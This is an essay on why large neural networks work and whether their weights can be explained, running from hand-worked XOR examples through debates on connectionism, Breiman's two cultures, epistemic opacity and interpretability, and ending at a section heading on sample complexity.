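# Why large neural networks work, and whether anyone understands their weights

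## What a trained network is and what there is to understand

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs by multiplying and adding numbers. People write the program, but an automatic procedure called training sets most of its numbers by adjusting them until the outputs fit a large collection of examples. Chatbots, image recognisers and translation systems all use such networks. The networks work much better than the older mathematical theory of learning would suggest, and the engineers who build them usually cannot say what a particular number is for.

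Since the early 1990s, researchers have disagreed about how much there is to understand in a trained network's weights. Some see the weights as numbers that happen to work, with little more to say about them. Others answer that building a network is not the same as explaining it. They think most of the explanation is still missing, but that researchers have now found parts of it.

### Neurons, layers and weights

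The basic part of a network is the neuron, or unit. Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook, trace the name to a simplified model of the brain cell from 1943, and add that modern language processing no longer draws on the biology. What remains is arithmetic. A neuron takes several numbers as input, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function f:

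a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The result, a, is the neuron's activation. A common choice for f is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. For example, ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−3) = 0.

Training sets both the weights and the biases, and for convenience we can call them all weights, or parameters. They stay fixed once training ends, while activations change with every new input.

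Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers. Without the nonlinear function f, a hundred layers could compute only what a single layer could, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum.

### A network worked by hand

XOR, or "exclusive or", is the smallest example worth working through. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1.

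Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that a single neuron with a yes-or-no output cannot compute exclusive or, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. Suppose the neuron gives 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero and 0 otherwise. The input (0,0) must give 0, so b is at most zero. The inputs (1,0) and (0,1) must give 1, so w₁ + b and w₂ + b are both above zero, and so is their sum, w₁ + w₂ + 2b. Since b is at most zero, subtracting one b cannot make that sum smaller, so w₁ + w₂ + b is also above zero. The neuron therefore gives 1 on (1,1), where it should give 0.

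Two layers are enough. Jurafsky and Martin print a solution, after an earlier textbook by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, that comes to this:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ − 2·h₂

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The weights of 1 on the inputs make h₁ a count of how many inputs are on. The −1 inside h₂ cancels a single active input, so h₂ stays at 0 unless both are on. When both are on, the −2 cancels the count of 2. The network therefore counts the active inputs and cancels the count if there are two. That description explains the network completely, and a reader who knows it could write down the weights from memory.

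Now compare this network:

y = 0.27·ReLU(3.7x₁ + 3.7x₂) − 5·ReLU(0.4x₁ + 0.4x₂ − 0.4)

On the four inputs, this network gives 0, 0.999, 0.999 and −0.002. It computes the same function as before, apart from the error introduced by rounding 1/3.7 to 0.27. For any positive number c, ReLU(c·z) equals c·ReLU(z), so multiplying a hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias by c and dividing its outgoing weight by c leaves the network's output unchanged. Here c is 3.7 for the neuron that counts and 0.4 for the neuron that detects a pair.

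The 5 has no purpose on its own. It matters only that 5 × 0.4 = 2, just as it matters that 0.27 × 3.7 is about 1 and that −0.4 divided by 0.4 is −1. The weights still serve the same purposes, but only through their products and ratios, so a single weight has no meaning apart from the rest. There are infinitely many sets of weights that compute the same function, one for every choice of the two scaling factors, and swapping the order of the hidden neurons gives a second version of each.

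So weights that look arbitrary may still have a short explanation. But this example gives too much reason for optimism, because somebody started with the explanation and chose the weights to match. A real network gets its weights from training, which doesn't supply an explanation.

### How training sets the weights

Training needs a measure of how wrong the network's outputs are, called the objective or loss. A simple one is the squared difference between the output and the correct answer. Gradient descent lowers the objective step by step. For each weight, it calculates the slope, meaning how fast the objective would change if that weight rose slightly, and moves the weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the objective.

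If the weight of −2 in the first XOR network had started out as −1, the output would still be correct for three of the four inputs, because h₂ is 0 for them. On (1,1), the output would be 2 − 1 = 1 instead of 0, an error of 1. The slope of the squared error with respect to this weight is twice the error times the activation h₂, or 2 × 1 × 1 = 2. With a step size of 0.1, the weight moves from −1 to −1.2, and the output falls to 0.8. The next step takes the weight to −1.36. After twenty steps, it is about −1.99.

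This calculation uses a slope and doesn't depend on knowing that the weight is there to cancel a double count. So a person can run the procedure, check every line, and get a working weight without knowing its purpose.

Real training starts from small random weights and adjusts them all together. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates the slopes for every layer by applying the chain rule of calculus backwards from the output. People still choose some values themselves, such as the number of layers and the size of the steps. A language model is usually trained to predict the next word of a text, and no one has to supply the correct answers because the text already contains them.

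Even in a slightly larger network, the purposes of the weights can be hard to see. 3Blue1Brown's *Analyzing our neural network*, a lesson from a mathematics education site, examines a network that recognises handwritten digits, with two hidden layers of 16 neurons and 13,002 weights and biases. It classifies about 96% of new images correctly. Its designer hoped that the first hidden layer would detect small edges and the second would assemble them into loops and strokes. Instead, pictures of the trained weights looked "almost random", with some loose blobs. The network also classified an image of pure noise as a 5 with high confidence. Good performance therefore does not guarantee that a network computes its answers in the way its designer intended. The weights may still have an explanation, since a person only looked at pictures of them and did not find the expected one.

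Current models are far larger. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). That is roughly 215 million times as many as the digit recogniser has, and reading them aloud at one a second would take almost 89,000 years. Anyone can download them. The model uses about 104 billion of them each time it runs. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3. According to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), Kimi K3's published configuration has 93 layers and 896 "experts", separate blocks of neurons of which only 16 are active at a time.

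Companies that keep their weights private often keep the sizes private too, so an open model has to serve as the guide. It is probably a fair guide, since *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro only 93 days behind the best proprietary models in early December. One exception is Grok 4.5, a closed model that Elon Musk has said is built on a base of 1.5 trillion parameters, according to Free Press Journal's *Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta At SpaceX & Tesla*.

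### Recipe, computation and generalisation

"Do we understand neural networks?" runs together several questions with different answers.

One can understand the training recipe, which is everything people write down to produce the weights. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists its parts as the architecture (how the neurons connect), the data, the task (the objective) and the learning rule (the update equation with its starting values and step sizes). Researchers understand this recipe about as well as they understand anything in science, because the equations are explicit and they can record every weight and activation at every step.

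One can also understand the computation that the finished weights perform. For XOR, this was "count the ones, and cancel the count if there are two". For a language model, it would be an explanation, in terms a person can follow, of how the model gets from a question to an answer. Knowing the recipe is not enough to explain this, since the digit recogniser's author had the whole recipe and still guessed wrong about the edges.

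And one can ask why the recipe yields weights that generalise, which is to say weights that also do well on examples outside the training set. XOR gives a small taste of the difficulty. Take a network built on another idea:

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

It measures how far apart the two inputs are, and it is right on all four examples, as is the counting network. But given the input (0.5, 0.5), the counting network produces 1 and this one produces 0. XOR has no correct answer for that input, but there is a correct answer for a photograph that was not in the training set. A large network can fit its training examples in countless ways, many of which are useless on new inputs. Training tends to lead to ones that do work, and the examples alone cannot explain why. According to Simon and colleagues, networks generalise better than the classical theories of learning can guarantee or explain.

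We can have one of these kinds of understanding without the others. We fully understand the computation of the XOR network above, but it has no training recipe because someone chose its weights. A theory of generalisation might likewise succeed without examining individual weights, much as physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without following its molecules. Simon and colleagues want a theory of roughly this sort, about coarse, measurable quantities. For the finer detail, they look to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer what trained networks compute.

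Much of the public disagreement about whether we understand neural networks comes from people answering different questions. An engineer who says "of course we understand it, it's matrix multiplication and gradient descent" is right about the recipe. Someone who says that nobody knows how a chatbot writes a poem is talking about the computation, and is also right for nearly all poems. Gyges makes both points in *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, saying that in most of the ways that matter we do not, then listing things we certainly do understand: the matrices, the training method, and the objective. Simon and colleagues likewise write that "nothing about the learning process is hidden" and that understanding of deep learning remains primitive. In their view, the difficulty is that too many visible parts interact at once.

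The word "just" is similarly misleading. A language model is just statistics about text, as Gyges grants, in the same sense that a river is just water. Knowing that a river is water tells you almost nothing about any particular river.

### Magic numbers

Programmers have a name for a number that sits in a piece of code with no sign of what it means. They call it a magic number. A line such as

price_after_tax = 1.05 * price

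works perfectly well, but a reader has to guess that 1.05 stands for a sales tax of 5%. Programming manuals have warned against the habit for decades, and the cure is to give the number a name. The cure is available because the number has a reason behind it. Whoever typed 1.05 knew about the tax, and the code merely fails to mention it.

As Gyges puts it, gradient descent carved all the details and no person did, so there is nobody to ask why trained weights have the values they do. The two sides dispute whether these weights are magic numbers in some deeper sense, with no reason to recover beyond the fact that they work.

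The answer is yes according to a family of positions that may be called the magic numbers view, though no established school goes by that name. On this view, training searched for numbers that do the job and found some. We can describe the search and test how well the numbers perform, but a true account of what they do would be about as long as the list of numbers itself. Gyges expects something like this for the most advanced systems, because where optimisation has left nothing wasted, the only correct explanation is the whole network. People could still use such networks, just as they drive cars without knowing how the engine works and doctors prescribe drugs whose molecular action is uncertain.

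The opposing view is that knowing where the numbers came from doesn't explain what they do, or why they keep working on new inputs. Someone who saw only the rescaled XOR network might well have wrongly called 0.27 and 5 inexplicable. Researchers have since found comparable explanations for some small networks that nobody designed by hand. The comparison with cars and drugs also leaves out the difficulty of verification. Gyges concedes that without understanding a model, it is much harder to verify that it will do what its users want and not something else. A digit recogniser that labels a patch of noise as a 5 with high confidence is a mild example of this problem.

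Simon and colleagues are as confident as anyone that a theory is coming, but they do not expect it to describe everything, since a map as detailed as the world would be as big as the world and of little use. Someone who holds the magic numbers view could agree with that. The two sides disagree about whether a theory that leaves out most of the weights can still be accurate enough to count as an explanation.

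## The argument that building is not explaining, from 1991 on

### What makers know

Many people assume that whoever builds a thing must understand it. Giambattista Vico, a philosopher in Naples, gave the classic statement of this idea in 1710: *verum et factum convertuntur*, the true and the made are interchangeable. According to Vico, people can be certain about geometry because they construct it, but only God can fully know nature, having made it. The physicist Richard Feynman left a better-known version on a blackboard at Caltech when he died in 1988: "What I cannot create, I do not understand."

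Feynman's sentence implies that anyone who understands a thing can create it. The converse doesn't follow, so the sentence doesn't support an engineer who says "we built it, so we understand it". Brewers, for example, made beer for thousands of years before anybody knew that yeast was alive.

Vico's maxim is stronger because it treats making something as both necessary and sufficient for knowing it. Engineers made the training recipe but not the weights, so a follower of Vico should grant them no special knowledge of the weights. The engineers may still hope that the recipe is all anyone needs to know. Psychologists were arguing about this by 1991, because some of them had built networks that behaved rather like people and had to decide whether this explained anything.

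### A network that reads aloud

Psychologists took up neural networks in the 1980s under the name of connectionism. Earlier computer models of the mind had manipulated symbols by explicit rules. *Scientific Models, Connectionist Networks, and Cognitive Science* (Green, 2001) recounts that these models crashed when information was missing and had difficulty learning a new subject from scratch. Networks did better. Green, a psychologist, had trained one on 80% of the standard transformations of propositional logic, such as turning "if p then q" into "not p, or q", and it got the remaining 20% right without further training.

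The most disputed model was Mark Seidenberg and James McClelland's 1989 network for reading aloud. English spelling makes this hard. "Pint" breaks the pattern of "mint" and "hint", yet readers who have never seen "zint" know how to pronounce it. According to Coltheart's *Connectionist Modelling and Cognitive Psychology*, most psychologists then accepted that people read words like "yacht" and "colonel" by looking them up in a mental lexicon, and read made-up words by applying general rules. Coltheart had claimed that no single procedure could do both. Seidenberg and McClelland answered with a network that had a single route from spelling to sound and no lexicon or rules.

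Michael McCloskey, a psychologist at Johns Hopkins University, argued in *Networks and Theories* (1991) that connectionist networks are neither theories of human cognition nor simulations of theories. A theory of reading has to describe what readers know about spelling and how they use it. Psychologists need at least a rough theory before they can write an ordinary simulation, because they have to program the procedure themselves. The designer of a network only has to choose the inputs, outputs, layers and learning rule. Training produces the procedure, so the designer may build a network that pronounces "pint" correctly without knowing how it does so.

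McCloskey didn't deny that Seidenberg and McClelland could describe their network in general terms, such as by saying that it spread its knowledge of each word over many weights. But they could not specify which regularities of English it had learned, or how the weights encoded them. Nobody would call a sealed box a theory of reading just because it read aloud exactly as people do. A network is easier to inspect than a sealed box, but somebody still has to figure out how it works.

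Later work showed that this was a real difficulty, not a quibble about the word "theory". In 1993, David Plaut and McClelland built a successor with 100 hidden neurons and trained it on about 3,000 words. It too was designed with one route, but they wondered whether training had created two by reserving some hidden neurons for exceptions like "pint" and using the rest for general patterns. Although they had designed the network, they had to run experiments to find out, and they found no sign of such a split.

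Coltheart called the layout that Plaut and McClelland designed the *network architecture*, and what they were searching for the *functional architecture*. Psychologists care about the functional architecture, and designing a network does not reveal it. Coltheart also doubted that the search had settled much. The training set contained about 700 exceptions and the network had only 100 hidden neurons, so each exception could not have had its own neuron. The result might have been different with 700 hidden neurons, and the choice of 100 was arbitrary.

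Suppose somebody did work out how such a network reads. That would still not show how people read. Training starts from random weights, Coltheart points out, and different starting points may lead to different solutions, only one of which need resemble the human one. Berkeley, in *Connectionism Reconsidered*, makes the same point with a pocket calculator, which according to Berkeley uses a method known as multiplication *à la russe*. To multiply 13 by 24, keep halving the first number, dropping any remainder, and keep doubling the second:

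| Halve | Double |
|---|---|
| 13 | 24 |
| 6 | 48 |
| 3 | 96 |
| 1 | 192 |

The numbers on the right that stand beside an odd number then add up to 312 (24 + 96 + 192), the same answer that school multiplication gives. A researcher who studied calculators to find out how children multiply would be badly misled, even though the calculator gets every answer right.

McCloskey did think networks could help psychologists develop theories. As Green describes the proposal, researchers could treat a network like a laboratory animal, doing experiments on it that they could not do on people and applying the lessons to people. Green objects that there is some reason to expect lessons from rats to apply to humans, because rats share a physiology and an evolutionary history with us, but networks share neither. Green adds that experiments on networks aren't really empirical, because running a program is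 only a long mathematical derivation whose result could not have been different.

The first objection is serious for psychology, but it doesn't apply to someone who wants to understand the network itself, because the findings then don't have to hold for humans. The second objection seems weak to me. The trillionth digit of pi also could not have been different, and people still have to compute it to find out what it is.

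### Seidenberg's reply

Seidenberg answered McCloskey in the same journal in 1993. He borrowed the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between descriptive and explanatory theories. A descriptive theory summarises the data from a particular set of experiments and predicts similar results, while an explanatory theory derives the data from a few principles that have independent support. Seidenberg held that connectionism could supply explanatory theories by combining general principles about how networks represent and learn things with facts about a particular subject, such as how English spelling relates to sound. Goldsmith (1998) gives a clear account of this reply in *Connectionist Modeling and Theorizing*.

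On this view, critics are wrong to look for the theory in the weights. Seidenberg listed the theoretical claims associated with the reading model. Some were broad, such as that readers have no separate stored entry for each word, and that one mechanism handles regular words, exceptions and made-up words. Others were narrower, such as the importance of word endings like "-int", or a link between the effects of how common a word is and how regular its spelling is. Seidenberg and McClelland had committed to some of these claims before they built anything, while others emerged from the modelling. Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording later defended a similar position about much larger networks.

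Green was unconvinced, and asked in *Are Connectionist Models Theories of Cognition?* what justifies each part of a theory. A rule in a grammar program is justified because the program makes a specific kind of mistake without it. For "unit 123" in a network, the answer is probably "No reason in particular", because the network would do about as well without it. If a network with 326 units matches human behaviour, nobody concludes that the mind uses 326 of anything, because 325 or 350 units would have done as well.

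Green then imagines a historian who trains a network to predict the outcome of political uprisings from factors such as the economy and popular morale. The network has 72 hidden units, and its predictions are excellent. When asked what the units stand for, the historian can only say that together they represent the situation. Green concludes that the historian has learned very little about revolutions, and would learn more only by interpreting what goes on inside the network.

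Goldsmith replies that Green has mistaken the network's units for the theory, when it is scientists who put forward theories and networks are tools that help them do it. Goldsmith's best example concerns deep dyslexia, in which people with brain damage make both errors of meaning when reading, like "dog" for "cat", and visual errors, like "cot" for "cat". Geoffrey Hinton and Tim Shallice had trained a network to get from spelling to meaning, and it made both kinds of error when they damaged it. To find out why, Plaut and Shallice varied almost everything about it: the task definition, the number and arrangement of units, the connections, the training procedure and the scoring method.

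The mixture of errors hardly changed from version to version. In all of them, word meanings were *attractors*, patterns of activity into which the network settles from any nearby pattern. Damage distorts the region around each attractor, so an input that used to settle on "cat" may settle on a neighbour instead, and neighbours can be close in meaning or in spelling. This is a good explanation, and it answers Green's challenge about unit 123, because nobody has to justify any individual unit if the result holds when the number of units changes.

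It also concedes much of McCloskey's argument. Hinton and Shallice already had a working network that made the right errors. The explanation came from further experiments on it and from the concept of attractors, which appears nowhere in the training procedure. So both sides could agree that explaining the network was a separate job from building it. They disagreed about how detailed the explanation had to be. Attractors account for the pattern of errors across many words, but they don't explain how a network reads "pint".

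Green also asserted that the hidden units of the logic network "simply cannot be characterized in logical" terms. This may have been true of that network, but it is not true of networks in general. In 1995, Berkeley and colleagues trained a network to tell valid arguments from invalid ones. When they plotted the activations of its hidden units, they found that it had developed rules closely resembling the textbook rules of deduction, though no one had put them there. At least for small networks, then, the fact that knowledge is spread over many units does not show that nobody can interpret those units.

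### Breiman's defence of prediction

Ten years after McCloskey, statisticians had a similar argument, and this time the famous paper sided with the opaque models. Leo Breiman, a Berkeley statistician who had also spent years as a consultant, published "Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures" in 2001. He pictured nature as a black box that turns variables x into a response y. Members of one culture assume a formula for the inside of the box, such as a weighted sum plus random noise, then fit it to data and draw conclusions from its coefficients. Members of the other treat the inside as unknown and look for any algorithm that predicts y from x on new cases. Breiman put 98% of statisticians in the first group and thought that their commitment to assumed formulas had led them to questionable conclusions.

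Breiman's main complaint was that a formula's coefficients describe the formula rather than nature. If the formula imitates nature badly, conclusions drawn from it may be wrong, however easy it is to read. Several formulas may also fit the data equally well. Suppose a statistician has 30 variables and wants the best equation that uses five of them. There are 142,506 ways to pick the five, and often many of the resulting equations fit almost as well as the best one, but each implies that different variables matter. Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one event.

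Breiman also reported results from a data set of 19 measurements on 155 hepatitis patients, where the task was to predict who would die. Logistic regression, a standard formula, was wrong 17.4% of the time. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees and that nobody can read as a whole, was wrong 12.3% of the time.

Breiman wanted accurate information about nature, not just good predictions, and saw a readable model as only one way to get it. To measure how much a variable such as a blood measurement matters, one can scramble its values and see how much worse a random forest's predictions become. Breiman trusted this measure more than a coefficient in a formula that predicts badly.

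The journal printed replies to the paper. The eminent statistician David Cox pointed out that people often want predictions for conditions unlike those in which they gathered their data. His examples were the future course of the British epidemic of variant CJD, the human form of mad cow disease, and the effect on American cancer rates of cutting medical X-rays by a tenth. Nobody can answer such questions directly from past cases, and Cox thought such predictions become more and more tentative without some understanding of the underlying process. Bradley Efron, of Stanford, wrote that the paper looked at both first and second glance like an argument for "black boxes with lots of knobs to twiddle", whereas he thought the point of science is to open black boxes.

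Efron returned to the subject in 2020 with an example that supports Cox. The data recorded the activity of 6,033 genes in 102 men, about half of whom had prostate cancer. When Efron trained a random forest on a random half of the men, it misclassified about 2% of the other half. When Efron instead trained it on the men with the lowest identification numbers, who had presumably joined the study first, and tested it on the rest, the error rose to 24%. Something had changed between the early and late participants, and the forest had relied on patterns that did not last. Breiman's test, accuracy on new cases, works well if the new cases come from the same source as the old, but users of an opaque model have little warning when they don't.

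Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, was still arguing against black boxes in August 2026, when Scallan (2026) interviewed her in *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*. Breiman had observed that a great many models can predict about equally well. Rudin argues, against Breiman, that when this happens a simple, readable model is likely to be among them, so there may be no need to accept an opaque one. This approach has worked well for tables of medical or criminal records, but nobody has found a readable model that does what a chatbot does.

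### What it is for a process to be opaque

So far "black box" has gone undefined. The philosopher Paul Humphreys supplied a definition while thinking about computer simulations. *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* quotes his 2009 version, in which a process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, meaning the steps that bear on what one can learn from it. Opacity in this sense depends on the person and the time, so the rescaled XOR network may be opaque to someone who sees it for the first time but not to the same person five minutes later. Humphreys calls a process *essentially* opaque to people if their nature makes it impossible for them ever to know all the relevant elements.

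Large language models easily qualify as opaque if every multiplication counts as relevant. Checking one multiplication a second, a person would need about 3,300 years to go through the 104 billion weights that Kimi K3.1 Pro uses for a single word. According to Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys opacity reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026), neither users nor engineers can survey the steps in real time, and it is far from obvious that they could always do so afterwards.

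Humphreys thought such systems could still be useful. An earlier post on the same blog, Crooked Timber (2026), traces this thought back about thirty years. Humphreys had noticed then that connectionist networks raised the same questions as Monte Carlo simulations, which calculate by drawing many random samples. Nobody can follow every sample, but scientists rely on the results anyway. A network might likewise be a good source of knowledge even if it is an inscrutable matrix.

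However, the definition fits almost any long computation, so it is a poor account of what is special about neural networks. A weather simulation runs through far more steps than a person could follow, yet its programmers chose each equation for a physical reason. A program that adds up a billion numbers is also opaque in Humphreys's sense, but that it adds them up is nearly all people want to know about it. In a book chapter, Claus Beisbart, a philosopher at the University of Bern, asks whether Humphreys's opacity is what causes the various complaints about machine learning (Beisbart 2026). He concludes that it is a partial cause, and that another is the lack of informative higher-level descriptions. This second cause matters more for the dispute over magic numbers, because researchers might discover a description that makes it unnecessary to follow 104 billion multiplications, which no discovery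 will enable a person to do.

Kathleen Creel's work on transparency, from 2020, separates three things that a person might know about a computation:

- *Functional transparency* is knowledge of the algorithm as a whole. For the XOR network, this is the rule of counting and cancelling.
- *Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm, down to the individual instructions.
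- *Run transparency* is knowledge of what happened on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the data.

A program with no mistakes in its code can still give wrong results, as happened in 1994 when a flaw in Intel's Pentium chip made some divisions come out wrong. For a trained network, engineers can have both the code and a full record of any run, but they usually lack functional transparency, which is knowledge of the algorithm that the network as a whole carries out.

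Florian Boge made a different distinction in 2022, between opacity about *how* a model works and opacity about *what* it has learned from its data. Users of a conventional simulation may be unable to follow how it reaches its result, but they know what it contains, because somebody put in terms for quantities such as air pressure and temperature. Users of a deep network often also don't know which aspects of the data it relies on. Boge concluded that science could face a new kind of gap between discovery and explanation. For example, a network might find a real pattern in particle collisions that physicists have no concept for.

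These distinctions overlap, and writers do not always say which one they mean. In *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, Greif observes that "opaque" and "transparent" sometimes refer to the computational parts of a system and sometimes to the whole model, and that they may describe either the system or the situation of the people who face it.

### Sullivan's argument and the answer to it

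All of this assumes that opacity gets in the way of understanding. Emily Sullivan, a philosopher then at Eindhoven University of Technology, denied that it has to. Sullivan (2022) was asking about the understanding scientists can get *from* a network, about skin cancer for example, and the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Scientists often understand a phenomenon with the help of a model whose inner workings they ignore.
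2. They can do so because the details of how a computer carries out a model usually don't matter. What matters is the model at a higher level, and a deep network is not completely dark at that level.
3. So the fact that a model is complex or a black box does not by itself prevent it from providing understanding.
4. When a model fails to provide understanding, the main reason is a lack of scientific evidence connecting it to the phenomenon. Sullivan calls this *link uncertainty*.

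Thomas Schelling's model of segregation illustrates the first and last steps. Schelling placed two kinds of household on a grid and let each household move if too few of its neighbours were of its own kind. Even when every household is content to be in a local minority, the grid ends up sharply divided. It makes no difference whether someone runs the model in software or with coins on a chessboard. But whether it explains segregation in Chicago depends on evidence about why people there move. Without that evidence, the model shows only how segregation could arise. *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* (Jensen, 2025) describes Sullivan as extending this analogy to machine learning. On this view, networks also provide only "how-possibly" explanations until someone reduces the uncertainty about the link between the model and the phenomenon.

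Sullivan then compares networks that are about equally opaque. In 2017, Andre Esteva and colleagues trained one to recognise skin cancer in photographs, and it did about as well as dermatologists. Doctors already had good evidence that a mole's appearance is related to whether it is malignant, so the link is fairly strong. The network can therefore help people understand how far appearance alone allows a diagnosis.

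Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski used a network to guess from dating-site photographs whether people were gay, and reported that it could tell which of two men was gay 81% of the time. They suggested that hormones before birth shape both the face and sexual orientation. The evidence for that link is weak, and critics soon pointed out that glasses, facial hair, make-up and camera angle could account for much of the result. We learn much less about the subject from this second network than from the first, even though its weights are no harder to interpret.

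I think the comparison establishes that link uncertainty can limit understanding by itself, but it doesn't settle whether opacity can too. Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart argue that it can, and that Sullivan's claim depends on what "understanding" means. An opaque network may provide understanding in a modest sense, such as grasping that a mole's appearance is enough to classify it. But scientists often want *explanatory* understanding, the ability to say why something is so. A doctor might want to know what distinguishes malignant moles from harmless ones. Räz and Beisbart say this requires understanding the network as well, because otherwise people cannot extract an explanation from it.

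An incident with skin images supports them. Akhila Narla and colleagues, some of whom had worked on Esteva's network, reported in 2018 that their algorithm was more likely to classify a mole as malignant if there was a ruler in the picture. Dermatologists tend to photograph a ruler beside the moles that worry them. The general evidence linking appearance to cancer was still strong, but researchers could discover that the network was partly relying on rulers only by investigating the network itself.

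Sullivan can partly accommodate this. In a later restatement, Sullivan says that what counts is the higher-level features a model relies on to make decisions and how they connect to the world, not the model's inner detail. A ruler is such a feature. That narrows the disagreement, because both sides now want to know which features a network uses, and neither requires following each multiplication. It also weakens the analogy with Schelling, who chose the features of his model and so knew what they were. In *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*, Sullivan acknowledges that machine learning models start from data, whereas traditional models start from a theory or hypothesis. Researchers have to discover a trained network's features before they can gather evidence about whether those features matter.

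### Understanding a model and understanding the world

Understanding a model is different from understanding the world through it, though the second may depend on the first. A person can understand Schelling's model perfectly and learn nothing about Chicago. AlphaFold 2, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins, has produced more than 200 million structures, a high proportion of them very accurate. Biologists who use these structures may, conversely, understand a disease better without knowing how the network predicted them. But they do not learn from the structures why a protein folds as it does.

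Not all understanding consists in having an explanation. In *Pragmatic Understanding and AI*, Stuart suggests that philosophers have concentrated on explanatory understanding partly because they used to treat understanding as a by-product of a good explanation, and partly because Humphreys's work offered a convenient starting point. Stuart thinks that opaque AI can still produce new understanding. An experienced user who knows what a chatbot does well and what it tends to get wrong clearly understands something about it. Users can have this practical understanding even if the magic numbers view is right.

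Researchers in mechanistic interpretability seek a more demanding kind of explanation. In 2025, Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi tried to define what counts as an explanation in their field. They require it to be about the trained model itself, to describe causes and mechanisms, to refer to things that exist in the network rather than convenient fictions, and to be falsifiable. Their main test is *explanatory faithfulness*, which requires an explanation to predict the network's intermediate activations as well as its outputs.

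The XOR network shows why that matters. Suppose someone says that the counting network measures how far apart its two inputs are. This explanation predicts all four outputs correctly, but it also implies that both hidden neurons should be at 0 when the inputs are (1,1), because those inputs are equal. Their actual activations are 2 and 1, so the explanation is false. McCloskey could have asked for this sort of test in 1991. It also resolves the problem of Berkeley's calculator, because two methods of multiplying that agree on every answer still differ in their intermediate steps.

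Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit that the whole enterprise rests on a conjecture they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which is roughly that humans can understand explanations of the important behaviour of neural networks. Someone who holds the magic numbers view rejects that principle for large models. A definition of explanation makes the disagreement testable case by case, because it specifies what a successful explanation would have to predict, but the definition alone cannot show who is right.

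Beisbart's October 2026 entry in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, is the broadest survey of these questions. It deals separately with AI as an object of knowledge and understanding, AI's contribution to knowledge, and its contribution to understanding. Opacity falls under the first heading. Beisbart notes that even computer scientists struggle to say why a system gives a certain output for a given input, or why some models do so well on new data. The first difficulty concerns the computation and the second concerns generalisation.

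Beisbart also distinguishes being justified in believing an output from understanding it. Given AlphaFold 2's record, we seem justified in believing its next prediction, or at least in thinking it an excellent approximation. This is a modest form of Breiman's position. It gives people a reason to use the network but doesn't explain the network or proteins, and Cox's warning about new conditions still applies.

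A person who asks for an "interpretable" model could mean any of these things. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, note that computer scientists who try to make machine learning interpretable soon face philosophical questions, because what counts as success depends on what understanding is. The table below separates the main senses discussed so far.

| What someone wants to understand | What would satisfy them |
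|---|---|
| The training recipe | A written account of the architecture, data, objective and update rule |
| A single run | A record of the relevant steps that a person could actually follow |
| The computation | A description short enough to follow that correctly predicts both the activations inside the network and its outputs |
| What the network has learned | A list of the features it relies on, including any rulers |
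| Why it generalises | A theory that predicts how well a recipe's weights will do on new examples |
| How to use it | Reliable expectations about where it succeeds and where it fails |
| The world, by means of the network | Evidence that the features it relies on are connected to the phenomenon, and an explanation of how |

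## Networks that memorise noise and the dispute over alchemy, 1989 to 2018

While psychologists argued about whether a network that reads aloud explained how people read, mathematicians were asking why such a network works at all. By 1989 they had proved a good deal about what networks can compute and how many examples they might need, but these results did not explain why the networks people built later worked.

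### What a network can compute

In *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators* (1989), Hornik, Stinchcombe and White asked whether the successes of neural networks reflected some deep ability or were "merely flukes". They proved that a network with one hidden layer can approximate practically any function as closely as desired if it has enough hidden neurons, a result known as the universal approximation theorem.

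A function with one input shows why. The neurons in the theorem use a "squashing" function, which climbs from 0 to 1 as its input grows. With a large enough incoming weight, such a neuron acts as a switch that turns on at a chosen point. Subtracting a switch that turns on at 0.4 from one that turns on at 0.3 gives a block that is 1 between those points and 0 everywhere else. If each block is scaled to the height of the curve at that place, enough blocks side by side add up to a staircase that follows the curve. Narrower steps follow it more closely but need more neurons.

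Because suitable weights exist, Hornik and colleagues concluded that any failure in practice must come from inadequate learning, too few hidden neurons, or a target that the inputs do not fully determine. But engineers usually face one of those three problems. The theorem doesn't specify how many neurons a task requires or guarantee that gradient descent will find the right weights. Quanta Magazine's *Foundations Built for a General Theory of Neural Networks* calls the result sweeping but "not so useful".

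The universal approximation theorem also gives no reason to expect correct answers on new inputs. Polynomials can approximate any continuous curve too, and a polynomial that passes through every data point may swing wildly between them. Hornik and colleagues also proved that n hidden neurons are enough to fit any n examples exactly, even if the answers are nonsense.

### How many examples it needs

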